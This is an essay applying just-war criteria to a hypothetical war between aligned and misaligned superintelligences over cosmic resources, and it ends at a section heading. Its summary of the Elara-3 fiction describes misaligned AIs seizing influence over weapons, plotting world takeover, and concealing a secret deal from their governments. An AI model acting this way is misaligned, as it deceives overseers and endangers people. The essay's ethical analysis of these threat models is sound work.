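# Just-War Criteria and War Between Aligned and Misaligned Superintelligences

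## What are the just-war criteria, and what kind of war would they judge here?

Just-war theory is the branch of ethics about when a war is permissible and how people may fight in it. It lies between realism, which holds that morality does not apply to war, and pacifism, which holds that nothing could justify one. Augustine of Hippo first outlined the theory in the fifth century. In the thirteenth, Thomas Aquinas set out three conditions: the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a rightful intention. *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order* (Stimson, 2026) credits later writers such as Francisco de Vitoria and Hugo Grotius with the remaining conditions: proportionality, a reasonable chance of success and last resort.

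In philosophy, jus ad bellum is the set of tests that a war as a whole must pass, both when leaders start it and when they decide whether to continue it. Separate rules, jus in bello, cover particular acts within the war.

The war considered here is hypothetical. A superintelligence that serves human values fights one that does not, for control of the matter and energy of the reachable universe. Theologians and jurists developed the just-war criteria for princes and states. Whether the criteria fit this war depends partly on which version of just-war theory one accepts.

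### The six criteria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, an entry by the philosopher Seth Lazar, lists six.

- Just cause: the war must answer a wrong, suffered or threatened, that is serious enough to justify war against the party responsible. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 in order to annex it, Kuwait had a just cause and Iraq had none.
- Legitimate authority: whoever takes a community to war must have the standing to do so. In 1950 the United Nations backed the defence of South Korea, but the US Congress, which holds the constitutional power to declare war, never declared one.
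- Right intention: the party must be fighting for the just cause and not using it as cover. Pope Innocent III excommunicated the army of the Fourth Crusade after it turned aside to sack Christian cities on behalf of Venetian creditors, a case that the historian H. W. Brands, in *Justifying war*, recounts.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful means would secure the just cause acceptably well. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq point out that UN inspectors had not finished searching for the weapons that Washington gave as its reason.
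- Reasonable chance of success: the war must be likely enough to achieve its aim, because otherwise it kills people for nothing. Stimson judges that the Allies had such a chance against Nazi Germany once they had marshalled their resources.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does must not be excessive in relation to the relevant good it achieves. The Iraq war caused about half a million deaths in eight years, directly or indirectly, by an estimate that the encyclopedia cites. Anyone who defends that war has to name a good large enough to outweigh them.

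Last resort and proportionality are easy to confuse because both weigh harm against good. Proportionality compares the war with letting the threat come true, while last resort compares it with every other way of dealing with the threat, including the various ways of giving in. Lazar gives the example of a person whose life is under attack. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, but if a blow to the head would stop the attack, killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

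Leaders have to make both judgements before they know how the war will go, so theorists usually work with expected harms, each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten risk of a million deaths counts as a hundred thousand deaths. This is a simplification, as Lazar acknowledges. Most philosophers also give extra weight to deaths that violate someone's rights, and more weight to intended deaths than to those merely foreseen. They disagree about which benefits should count, and Thomas Hurka's theory of relevant goods is one answer.

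Keith Tidman, in *Just War Theory*, takes the familiar view that a just war must satisfy all six criteria. In the encyclopedia, Lazar argues that only necessity and proportionality are strict requirements, and that the other four matter because they help determine whether a war meets those two. A war with poor odds is usually disproportionate because it does great harm for little likely gain. But a people facing extermination may be justified in fighting at very long odds if surrender means death anyway.

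Lazar seems right about that case, but the view has a drawback that grows with the stakes. If everything comes down to weighing, a large enough benefit could outweigh almost any failure on the other criteria. Ordinary wars never offer benefits that large, but a war over the reachable universe might.

### States or individuals

Contemporary theorists are either traditionalists or revisionists. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the main statement of the traditional view, which stays close to international law. On this view, only states may go to war, and they may do so to defend themselves or another state, or to stop the gravest atrocities. Walzer argues that a state has a right to defend itself because it protects its citizens' lives and liberty, shelters the common life they have made over generations, and embodies a kind of social contract among them. He also holds that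 soldiers on both sides may kill one another, whatever they are fighting for.

Revisionists begin with the individual, and many of them think that killing in war needs the same justification as killing anywhere else. David Rodin used that premise against Walzer in the bloodless invasion objection, which imagines an invading army that will take what it wants and kill only if people resist. If the right of national defence comes from citizens' rights to life, the victims have no right to fight, since their lives are in danger only if they do. Most people reject that conclusion. Some revisionists reply that nobody can know in advance that an invasion will stay bloodless. Others say that people have a political interest in governing themselves, and that enough of these interests together can justify a war.

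Jeff McMahan's work addresses who may be targeted in war. He and those who follow him argue that people become liable to attack, meaning they lose their right not to be attacked, when they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Lazar (2017), in *Just War Theory*, illustrates this view with the Kurdish fighters who rescued Yazidis from the Islamic State. They threatened their enemies' lives, but they did no wrong and lost no rights. A commander-in-chief who orders an unjust invasion is liable even if he never touches a weapon.

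Lazar, who leans towards the traditional conclusions, raises a serious objection to this account, which he calls the responsibility dilemma. Many soldiers on an unjust side contribute little to its threats, and many civilians contribute something by paying taxes or working in war industries. A high threshold for liability would make most soldiers immune from attack, which is close to pacifism, while a low one would make a great many civilians targets.

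The revisionist version is still easier to apply to a war between AIs. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) defines war as armed conflict between political communities that are states or mean to become states. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals is not such a community. It has no citizens to protect, and no common life or social contract in Walzer's sense, so Walzer's grounds for a right of defence do not apply to it. An aligned AI may act for people who do have these things, so the traditional theory may apply to one side of the war. Revisionists ask whether an agent is responsible for a wrongful threat, who would suffer from that threat, and what it would take to stop it. These questions apply to any agent, even if neither side is a state. The responsibility dilemma might also be less severe, because a single AI could direct its whole side, but it would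 still arise for any humans or lesser AIs working under that AI's direction. These are inferences from the theory, since neither McMahan nor Lazar was writing about AI.

Legitimate authority is harder to apply here. Lazar accepts the revisionist point that people need nobody's permission to defend life and liberty. But a war for a community's political interests needs that community's authorisation, because fighting without it overrides those same interests. By the same reasoning, an aligned AI could act at once to stop a massacre, but would need something like a mandate to fight a war over humanity's claim to distant galaxies.

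There are two reasons for caution. First, liability presupposes responsibility, and it is far from settled whether an AI can be responsible for anything. Stimson, writing about present-day military software, says that algorithms "cannot bear guilt". Second, revisionists often test their principles on invented cases involving meteorites or mind control. Lazar warns that intuitions become less trustworthy the further a case is from lived experience, and a war over galaxies is very far from it.

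### A tradition under challenge

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV called just-war theory "now outdated" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical mainly about artificial intelligence, because people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war. He later told journalists that it dates from centuries when people could not imagine the destructive power of modern weapons.

Pope Leo rejected less of just-war theory than the headlines suggested, according to Winright (2026) in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*. The encyclical keeps a right of self-defence "in the strictest sense", and it appeals to last resort and proportionality in its remarks on autonomous weapons and aggression. Others in the Church want to go further. In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, Cardinal Robert McElroy (2026) welcomes that peace-building and nonviolence are moving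 towards the centre of Catholic teaching.

Stimson's lecture that July defends the theory and compares abuse of it to counterfeit money, which is a reason to enforce standards, not to abolish currency. The analogy is a logical reply to the charge of abuse, but it is less likely to persuade anyone who doubts that the standards restrain real governments. Brands notes that Germany claimed self-defence when it invaded Belgium in 1914 and Poland in 1939, as Japan did over Pearl Harbor. A superintelligence could make the same claim far more persuasively.

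The Pope's other complaint, about destructive power, bears more directly on a war between superintelligences. The just-war tradition already takes this into account. As Stimson points out, the Catholic Catechism gives great weight to modern means of destruction in judging proportionality. Someone who accepts only strict self-defence still has to apply the old criteria when deciding what counts as an attack, whether anything short of force would stop it, and how much damage is too much.

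### The parties and the prize

Here, an aligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human that reliably acts on the values of the people it serves. A misaligned superintelligence is equally capable but has goals that conflict with those values. Its goals might be worthless by human standards, partly valuable, or harmful. How bad it would be for such an AI to control a galaxy depends a good deal on which of these kinds of goals it has.

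Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. They are vast but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today can never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can currently observe. Ord's estimate of the limit assumes the standard cosmological model, and he cautions that a different model could change it.

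It is also an upper bound, since it assumes travel at the speed of light. A fleet that maintains a constant fraction of that speed can reach the same fraction of the distance. At half the speed of light, it could reach half the distance and an eighth of the volume, or roughly 2.5 billion galaxies.

A civilisation that delays expanding into space loses access to about three galaxies each year, or one part in five billion of those it could reach. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that even a tiny improvement in a civilisation's chance of success would be worth a year's wait. This loss therefore gives nobody much reason to hurry into a war, although a rival who is already expanding might.

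### The Elara-3 scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a work of fiction from the AI Futures Project, is the fullest published story of such a dispute. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about dangerous AI development. The group has since called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

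In the story, an American company called Elaris Labs has an aligned AI, Elara-3. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 from a rival American company and Deep-2 from China, have joined forces. By late 2027 they have influence over the weapons of several countries and access to biological agents. They estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect it to fall because the United States has far more computing power and will soon improve Elara-3 well beyond them.

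In December an Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the pressure, that these AIs do not fear retaliation the way human leaders do, and that the United States is well placed to make a deal. The Americans limit their military response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

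Agent-4 and Deep-2 then approach Elara-3 directly. They say they are willing to use everything they have to try to take control, but that a settlement would be better for everyone. They care little about Earth and will leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of the rest of the universe. After negotiation, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 holds 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

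The weaker side thus gets three quarters. Agent-4 and Deep-2 know they would probably lose an all-out war, but they can ask for so much because Elara-3 is averse to both death and destruction and risk. Like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller but certain share to a gamble that could lose everything. Its opponents are closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant if they merely survive, and they would risk annihilation to gain whole galaxies.

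For those two reasons, Elara-3 accepts a quarter of space, even though fighting would offer an expected share of more than half if its side is more likely than not to win and the winner takes all. On Ord's count, and assuming galaxies are evenly spread, Elara-3 keeps 5 billion galaxies and gives up 15 billion.

The two reasons also relate differently to just-war theory. Proportionality and last resort require a party to weigh death and destruction. Risk aversion is an attitude to gambles, and a theorist who simply multiplies harms by their probabilities gives it no weight. Someone could therefore agree with Elara-3 about the horror of war and still think that it gave up too much of humanity's share.

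The deal needs enforcement because either side might break it if it gained an advantage. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to police a public arms-control treaty among nations and, secretly, the division of space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes most of a year. For the first few months, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI, station inspectors at the clusters still running, and accept heavy surveillance. They then fit the large clusters with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI on them, and the data centres gradually come back online from the spring. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House agrees. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty. The settlement holds, and in later decades humanity spreads among the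 stars, "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential".

The scenario was written to explore a possibility and is not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Its author says in a note that it also seemed plausible that the deal would collapse and world war would follow, but that the branch in which the deal holds was "more tractable to model". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project comments that events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining would still recognise the situation, in which both sides prefer a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it.

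The scenario also departs from the pure case because Elara-3 is superhuman but not yet superintelligent when it makes the deal, and it is loyal to the United States and its allies, not to humanity as a whole. The location of the fighting matters more for the criteria. The AIs in the story are bargaining over space, but their war would take place on Earth, with missiles and engineered viruses, and would kill people. A war between superintelligences that had already spread across many galaxies might kill few humans or none, and ruin vast numbers of stars.

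## What could a misaligned superintelligence do that would justify war against it?

In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) argues that a war has a just cause only if those it must attack pose a threat of unjustified harm and bear enough moral responsibility for that threat. The war must also respond to a wrong, so the prospect that victory would make the universe better is not enough.

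By that standard, the clearest cause for war against a misaligned superintelligence is an attempt to kill or enslave people. Endangering everyone comes next, then creating vast suffering. Seizing unclaimed galaxies is a much weaker cause, and misusing its own galaxies is the weakest. Breaking a settlement could fall almost anywhere on this list, depending on which promise the AI breaks. The ranking is an inference, since McMahan was writing about human wars.

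### Killing and enslaving

Even David Rodin, who rejects the usual right of national self-defence, accepts force against genocidal aggression. In *The Myth of National Self-Defence* (2014), he distinguishes it from political aggression. Genocidal aggression, in his broad sense, threatens the vital interests of much of a population: their lives, bodies, homes or freedom from slavery. A political aggressor wants territory, resources or control of the government, and turns violent only if people resist.

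The aggressor need not hate its victims. Rodin includes pirates and raiders who have no wish to destroy anyone as a group. An AI that took Earth apart for its materials would qualify even if it was indifferent to the people living there. An AI that carefully moved everyone off the planet first would probably qualify too, since Rodin treats the permanent loss of one's home as a threat to a vital interest.

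In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith separates two fears about misaligned AI that people often conflate: that it will kill everyone and take their things, and that it will fill the universe with things of no value, such as paperclips. He argues that only the killing and theft would clearly make the AI an aggressor that people may fight as they would fight an invader.

### Breaking a settlement

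Breaking a settlement over cosmic resources would be wrong, but a broken promise does not by itself justify killing. Rodin makes a similar point about Kraft's 2010 takeover of the chocolate maker Cadbury. Cadbury was a self-governing community nearly two centuries old, with its own values and way of life, yet nobody proposed to defend it with lethal force. Rodin then supposes that Kraft had used fraud, and that only killing one of its officers could have stopped the takeover. He expects most people to think the killing would still be wrong.

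What the broken promise protected matters more than the breach itself. In the Elara-3 story, an attack on the enforcer, Consensus-1, would leave people with little protection. Rodin regards depriving a population of an effective state as genocidal aggression, because people today need a state to secure almost all their other rights, and the same reasoning applies to the loss of an enforcer.

If the AI instead took a few galaxies from humanity's share, the breach would be closer to theft. But because the AI had agreed in the settlement that those galaxies were humanity's, it could no longer claim that they belonged to nobody. A breach is also evidence of what the AI will do next, although that matters more for striking first than for just cause.

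### Endangering everyone

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three harms that a single rogue star system could impose on all the others, even if defence is so strong that the rogue system could conquer nobody. It could join a race for resources that burns up stars just to make probes go faster. It could also create suffering on an astronomical scale, or set off a catastrophe that spreads across galaxies.

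Vacuum decay is the usual example of such a catastrophe. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it is not, an extremely high-energy experiment, perhaps needing the output of a star or more, might tip one region into a more stable state. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. Nobody could detect it before it arrived, since no signal travels faster than light, and there is no known defence.

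Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* uses risks like this to argue against unplanned expansion. Settled star systems would be numerous and powerful, and their values would drift apart. If any one of them could destroy everything, safety would depend on all of them choosing not to. Stone quotes Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk in each century.

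A tiny risk from each system can add up to a large one when there are many systems. If each of N systems independently has a chance p of setting off a catastrophe in a century, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 billion systems and a chance of one in 100 billion for each, that is about 63 per cent per century.

Two of the assumptions are uncertain. First, the danger may not exist. Stone's probability that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent. Second, the systems may not be independent. Advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views or run the same AI, and Stone considers convergence one of the best reasons to be less alarmed.

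If the mere ability to trigger vacuum decay made a star system liable to attack, every powerful system would be liable, including those that humans settle. So to be liable, the AI would have to be doing something dangerous, such as building a machine that it knows might set off the decay.

A misaligned superintelligence could do something that justifies war against it without intending any harm. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, imagines a driver who maintains his car and drives carefully, but loses control through freak bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to lethal force, even though he is not to blame, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a tiny risk to other people. An AI that ran a dangerous experiment for its own purposes would be taking the same kind of risk with everyone's lives. Even a one-in-a-million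 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

### Creating suffering

A misaligned AI might create conscious digital minds and make them suffer, out of cruelty or because suffering minds were useful to it. The closest human precedent for stopping it is humanitarian intervention, which means using force to protect people from their own government. The usual threshold is high. The Responsibility to Protect, which UN members endorsed in 2005, covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, but not ordinary repression.

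McMahan gives a reason to think lesser wrongs can add up to a just cause for war. He imagines a government that restricts worship, censors the news, bans strikes, forces some people into jobs, rigs elections and jails dissenters for short periods. None of these wrongs alone would justify killing the officials responsible. But each official is liable to some harm for each wrong, and together those harms could be as bad as death. Ending all the wrongs at once might then be a just cause for revolution or intervention. An AI running trillions of mildly miserable minds might provide a just cause for war in a similar way, although the wrongs would add up across victims rather than across kinds of wrong.

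Carlsmith mostly argues for leaving agents with strange values alone, but he makes an exception for suffering. Nobody may abuse a child, even in their own living room, because the child has boundaries too. He extends the same protection to digital minds. People who respect boundaries can therefore support crossing one to stop a worse violation inside it.

On scale alone, the mass suffering of digital minds could be the strongest cause for war. Forethought warns of suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. This cause ranks lower here because the facts would be so hard to establish. Observers in another galaxy would have to determine whether a distant computer was running minds, whether those minds were conscious, and whether they were in pain. Forethought, discussing a different problem, suggests that computers running two quite different kinds of mind would probably look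 much the same from space.

### Taking galaxies without bloodshed

In a cosmic version of the bloodless invasion, the AI harms nobody. It sends out probes, takes one galaxy after another, and announces that it will use force only against anyone who gets in its way.

Rodin starts from a highwayman who demands your money or your life. The highwayman threatens your money directly, but he threatens your life only if you resist. John Locke held that the victim may kill such a robber. Rodin thinks Seth Lazar has refuted Locke by showing that the argument is circular. Suppose a victim wants to stop a mugger by throwing a grenade that would also kill several children nearby. The mugger would shoot back if he could, but the victim cannot cite that danger to justify the grenade. The justification for resisting has to come from what the mugger directly threatens, which is only the money.

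Rodin goes further than Lazar. Barricading a road would normally be a proportionate response to an invader who wants territory. But if the invader will respond by killing people, those deaths are a foreseeable result of the barricade and count against building it. They count for less because the invader would be the wrongdoer, but for more because the defender has a special duty to protect the people who would die.

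To test which consideration is stronger, Rodin describes an armed man who moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family do all the work. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects that most people would think it wrong to fight unless the man was likely to kill someone anyway.

Some replies to Rodin apply better to galaxies than others. In *Against the Odds*, a defence of Ukraine's resistance to Russia, Lang (2024) doubts that anyone should trust a conditional threat. Someone willing to kill you for your house has shown no regard for you, and he will be harder to resist once he has moved in. This seems the best reply for a misaligned superintelligence, because each galaxy it takes could add to its power over everyone else. The reply is weaker if defence is much easier than attack, since people could then stay safe in the galaxies they kept.

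Lang also considers how much is at stake. Killing someone to protect a single vote seems wrong, but killing one saboteur to save a whole democracy does not. But as he points out, a war to save a democracy also kills many more people. In *Dignity, Self-Respect, and Bloodless Invasions*, Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that each invader shares responsibility for violating the political rights of millions, which might make each one liable to lethal force. That would not justify the deaths of civilians, who are not liable, and Bazargan-Forward regards those deaths as the more serious form of the problem.

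Bazargan-Forward's main reply is that many conquests take away more than political rights. They impose a way of life that stops people from seeing their own lives as worthwhile, and people are morally permitted to kill to prevent that. This argument would apply to an AI that ruled humans as inferiors, but not to one that took galaxies nobody had visited and left humans to govern themselves.

Lang's own argument is about escalation. If a mugger demands £50, you may at least push him away. If he responds by trying to kill you, you may kill him to save your life. If you know in advance that this will happen, Lang sees no reason to wait before killing him. Lazar's charge of circularity does not apply, because protecting the £50 is enough to justify a push. But Rodin also claims that even a push can be wrong if you can foresee that it will get innocent people killed. Lang thinks that a mugger's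 readiness to kill should not take away a right you already had. That is persuasive when only you and the mugger are at risk, but much less so when your children are too.

Rodin's argument depends heavily on innocent people dying. If only machines fought, over an empty galaxy, there might be no deaths, and most of his objection would no longer apply. It would apply in full if the AI could retaliate against Earth.

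### Who owns an unreached galaxy?

The bloodless invasion argument depends on the invader taking something that belongs to its victims. Carlsmith doubts this is true of distant galaxies, which he says are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. He compares competition for them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land.

Locke also gave the classic account of how unowned things become property. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he argues that people acquire land by mixing their labour with it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Observing a galaxy or planning to go there is not labouring on it, so on his account neither humanity nor the AI owns it before anyone arrives.

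How much the first to arrive may take depends on how one reads Locke's proviso. On a strict reading, nobody could claim very much, because there are limited reachable galaxies and each one taken leaves fewer for everyone else. Robert Nozick's looser reading requires only that nobody end up worse off overall, and it allows the taker to compensate others for their losses. An AI might satisfy Nozick's reading while claiming most of the universe, if it gave people technology that improved their lives more than the lost galaxies would have.

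Locke also thought that people should take no more than they can use before it spoils. Either side would break that rule if it burned up stars to speed up its probes in a race against the other. The proviso also applies to both sides, so if an AI can own things at all, a human fleet that claimed every reachable galaxy would fail the strict reading.

Cécile Fabre's *Cosmopolitan War* (2012) offers a different basis for fighting over resources. She argues that very poor people can have a just cause for war against affluent people who wrongfully deny them what they need for a decent life. Her argument depends on need, and humanity does not need billions of galaxies when the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. By Fabre's reasoning, people could fight an AI that took the Sun's light or hemmed them in until they could no longer support themselves, but they could not fight merely for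 a larger share of a vast surplus.

An AI that seized unclaimed galaxies might therefore do wrong by taking more than its fair share, but this would be much less serious than attacking people. Such a wrong could justify blocking the AI's probes or racing it to the next galaxy. It is much harder to see how it could justify a war that would put people's lives at risk.

### Wasting its own share

That leaves an AI that keeps to its share, threatens nobody, causes no suffering and fills its galaxies with paperclips.

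To examine this case, Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members love making paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their backyards. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors and fans of noise music. He then supposes that hard work and fair dealing make the sect more powerful than everyone else combined. Other people keep ample room for their own projects, but the sect turns most of the universe into paperclips.

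He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He also thinks it would be very different from someone killing everyone and taking their things, and would not justify the same kind of violence. His reason is partly practical. The more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more force there will be, unless everyone ends up with the same values.

Anyone who judges outcomes by total value will find this hard to accept. If each galaxy that Elara-3 gave up could support trillions of happy lives, losing those galaxies might be worse than any war in history. But McMahan requires that a just cause involve a wrong, and it is hard to say whom the AI has wronged, because the people who might have lived there will never exist.

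A recent revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes an argument by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich that an agent can be liable to force for acting impermissibly, all things considered, even if it threatens no one's rights. On this view, if it is impermissible to waste a galaxy, an AI could be liable to force for doing so even though it has no victims.

But a rule that let the strong seize resources from anyone who wasted them would permit war on most of humanity. Carlsmith points out that almost everyone wastes resources by a strict utilitarian standard. Jim watches bad television when he could be listening to Mozart, and human bodies are themselves an inefficient use of atoms. The rule would also permit a paperclip maximiser to seize humanity's resources, as people fear it will.

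Carlsmith seems right that bad use alone is not a just cause, but the case for boundaries has a weak point. Many people who believe in rights accept overriding them when enough is at stake, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the value of a transformed universe could easily exceed whatever threshold they set.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai worries that our descendants might spend millions of years on moral philosophy, work out what is truly valuable, and then discover that they control only a small part of the universe because they gave the rest away. Dai would therefore keep resources for now, since they can always be shared later. Carlsmith replies that the programmers of the first superintelligence could say the same about sharing power with the rest of humanity. Dai answers that not taking power away from people is different from giving AIs power they do not yet have.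 Whoever is right, Dai's worry is a better reason for refusing to hand over galaxies than for fighting to get them back, since a war could also destroy options.

Carlsmith also stipulates that his paperclip sect will always respect other people's boundaries. We would have no such guarantee about a real misaligned AI. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, suggests that boundaries may be enforceable only while technology is immature, and that AIs willing to ignore them might outcompete the rest. If so, peaceful paperclippers may be rare. Even then, fear of what a particular AI will do later is a different cause for war from disapproval of what it makes.

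### Can an AI be liable to attack?

A just cause requires someone who is liable to attack. A superintelligence is an unusual candidate because its developers, perhaps by accident, gave it goals it did not choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this would affect its liability.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of self-defence would make an AI liable to attack for posing an unjust threat, wherever its goals came from. In one of her cases, a villain pushes an innocent fat man off a cliff towards you, and the man will crush you unless you impale him on your umbrella. Thomson argues that you may kill him because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. The usual objection is that a falling boulder cannot violate anyone's rights, because it cannot have duties, and a man in free fall seems no different. The Stanford entry suggests that Thomson could reply by restricting her account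 to moral agents. Someone applying it to an AI would then have to show that the AI is a moral agent, which her original account seemed to make unnecessary.

McMahan's account requires moral responsibility but not blame. Michael Otsuka, who holds a similar view, says that responsible agents are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger. A superintelligence would normally meet the last two conditions, but it is less clear whether it would be of sound mind. The fact that it did not choose its goals is not enough to show that it isn't, since human aggressors did not choose their upbringing or their deepest desires either.

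A better excuse would be that training had left the AI unable to respond to moral reasons. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016, published under the name Bazargan), Bazargan-Forward discusses people whose cognitive impairments make it extremely hard to recognise what is right and act on it. Such people are minimally responsible for the threats they pose. On McMahan's account, minimal responsibility can be enough to make someone liable to defensive force, because if someone has to suffer, it is fairer that the person who created the danger does than the victim. Minimal responsibility also limits how much force is fair. An AI with this excuse could be liable to destruction for trying to kill everyone, but not for taking a few more galaxies than it should.

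Other accounts are more demanding. Some philosophers hold that only a blameworthy attacker is liable, so an AI that could not respond to moral reasons might keep its rights even while it was killing people. On Jonathan Quong's account, a responsible attacker is liable only if it treats its victims as if they lacked rights that they have. An AI that killed people for their atoms would be treating them this way.

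The AI's developers may share responsibility for the threat, since they might have built it without enough care. McMahan argues that when several parties are responsible for a threat and the harm involved in stopping it cannot be divided among them, the most responsible party should bear it. That might be the developers. But he also holds that people are liable to harm only when harming them helps to achieve something, and attacking a laboratory would do little good once its AI had spread through space.

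If the AI is not responsible at all but still has moral rights, it is not liable to attack on McMahan's account. People could justify attacking it only as the lesser evil, which requires the good achieved to be substantially greater than the harm. Saving eight billion lives would easily qualify. The war would then be justified but not wholly just, because it would wrong the AI.

An AI without any moral standing would raise none of these problems. Destroying it would not wrong it, so the only moral limits would come from the war's other effects. Carlsmith would hesitate to treat a superintelligence as lacking moral standing. He doubts that current ideas about consciousness are sound enough to rely on so heavily in moral judgments, and he is open to extending tolerance and respect to sophisticated agents even if they are not conscious.

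## May an aligned superintelligence strike first?

An aligned superintelligence might conclude that its rival was going to attack long before the rival had harmed anyone. Just-war theorists generally accept pre-emptive war, which forestalls an attack that is about to happen, but they are much more doubtful about preventive war, which forestalls a danger expected later. The distinction depends on imminence, and rivals light years apart may never see an imminent attack.

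### Pre-emption and prevention

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, American sympathisers were using it to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. Canadian militiamen crossed the border, set fire to the ship and sent it over Niagara Falls. One American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Nuremberg Tribunal later applied his words to Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark.

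Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met Webster's standard. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the affair, cites a historian who thought it hardly did, but adds that many others think it did.

Some lawyers, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, would not allow even pre-emption. The UN Charter protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and they take those words literally. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, one worry behind their reading is that any exception would replace a clear rule with a vague one.

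Michael Walzer thought Webster's formula too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an obvious intent to injure, active preparations that make the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. In his main example, the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel struck first after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and moved its army up to Israel's border. Walzer judged the strike justified, even though he thought Egypt might have been content to keep the straits closed without a war.

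Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and Israel had no reason to expect an attack on any particular date. But a government newspaper in Baghdad had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". The reactor would also soon be running, and bombing it then would have spread radioactive material. The raid was illegal, and other countries condemned it. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, nevertheless thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate. It arguably passes Walzer's test too, which suggests that his test is much more permissive than Webster's.

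### A licence that both sides could use

People who defend a preventive war usually make two claims: that their security is worth defending, and that fighting now would be better than fighting later. The legal philosopher David Luban (2004) accepts in *Preventive War* that both can be true in a particular case, but he objects to turning them into a general rule. He judges a moral rule by how well it would work if most states mostly followed it, and he thinks this one would work terribly.

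A universal right to wage preventive war would permit too many wars. Even Henry Kissinger warned before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that such a right would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban gives other examples, such as Israel and Syria, or the United States and the Soviet Union whenever either saw a chance to strike.

The rule would also depend on judgements that people make badly. Reasonable people disagree about distant risks, and leaders usually reason less well when the stakes are high. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. Nobody can check these judgements after a war, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

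Luban's most important point for two superintelligences is that a rule letting each state attack based on its own guess about the future creates some of the danger it is supposed to address. Each state becomes a threat to the other, and each may then attack because of that threat. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem, in which I may have to shoot you in self-defence to stop you from shooting me in self-defence. Luban also worries about dishonest leaders, but gives this less weight because his other objections apply even when everyone is sincere.

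A superintelligence would probably forecast better than a cabinet and be less likely to panic, which weakens the objection about bad judgement. Schelling's trap would remain, because even two excellent forecasters would have reason to fear each other if each knew that the other felt entitled to strike first.

Luban does make an exception, allowing preventive war against rogue states that pose a serious threat. Those who favour prevention often cite the failure to stop Hitler in the 1930s, and Luban thinks they have a point, but one that depends on what Hitler's regime was like. Hitler had championed aggression from the start of his career and acted on it, so German rearmament should have left little doubt about his aims. Under Luban's exception, only the threatened country may fight the preventive war. The rogue state's own deliberate actions must physically threaten that country's people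 and homeland, and a threat to the growth of its living standards is not enough.

These limits carry over fairly well. A misaligned AI that had already tried to seize weapons or kill people would look like a rogue state, and an aligned AI could act on behalf of the people in danger. An AI that merely had strange goals, or was merely on course to claim most of the galaxies, would not qualify. Going to war over the galaxies would be much closer to fighting for a higher standard of living than to defending a homeland.

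### Liability before an attack

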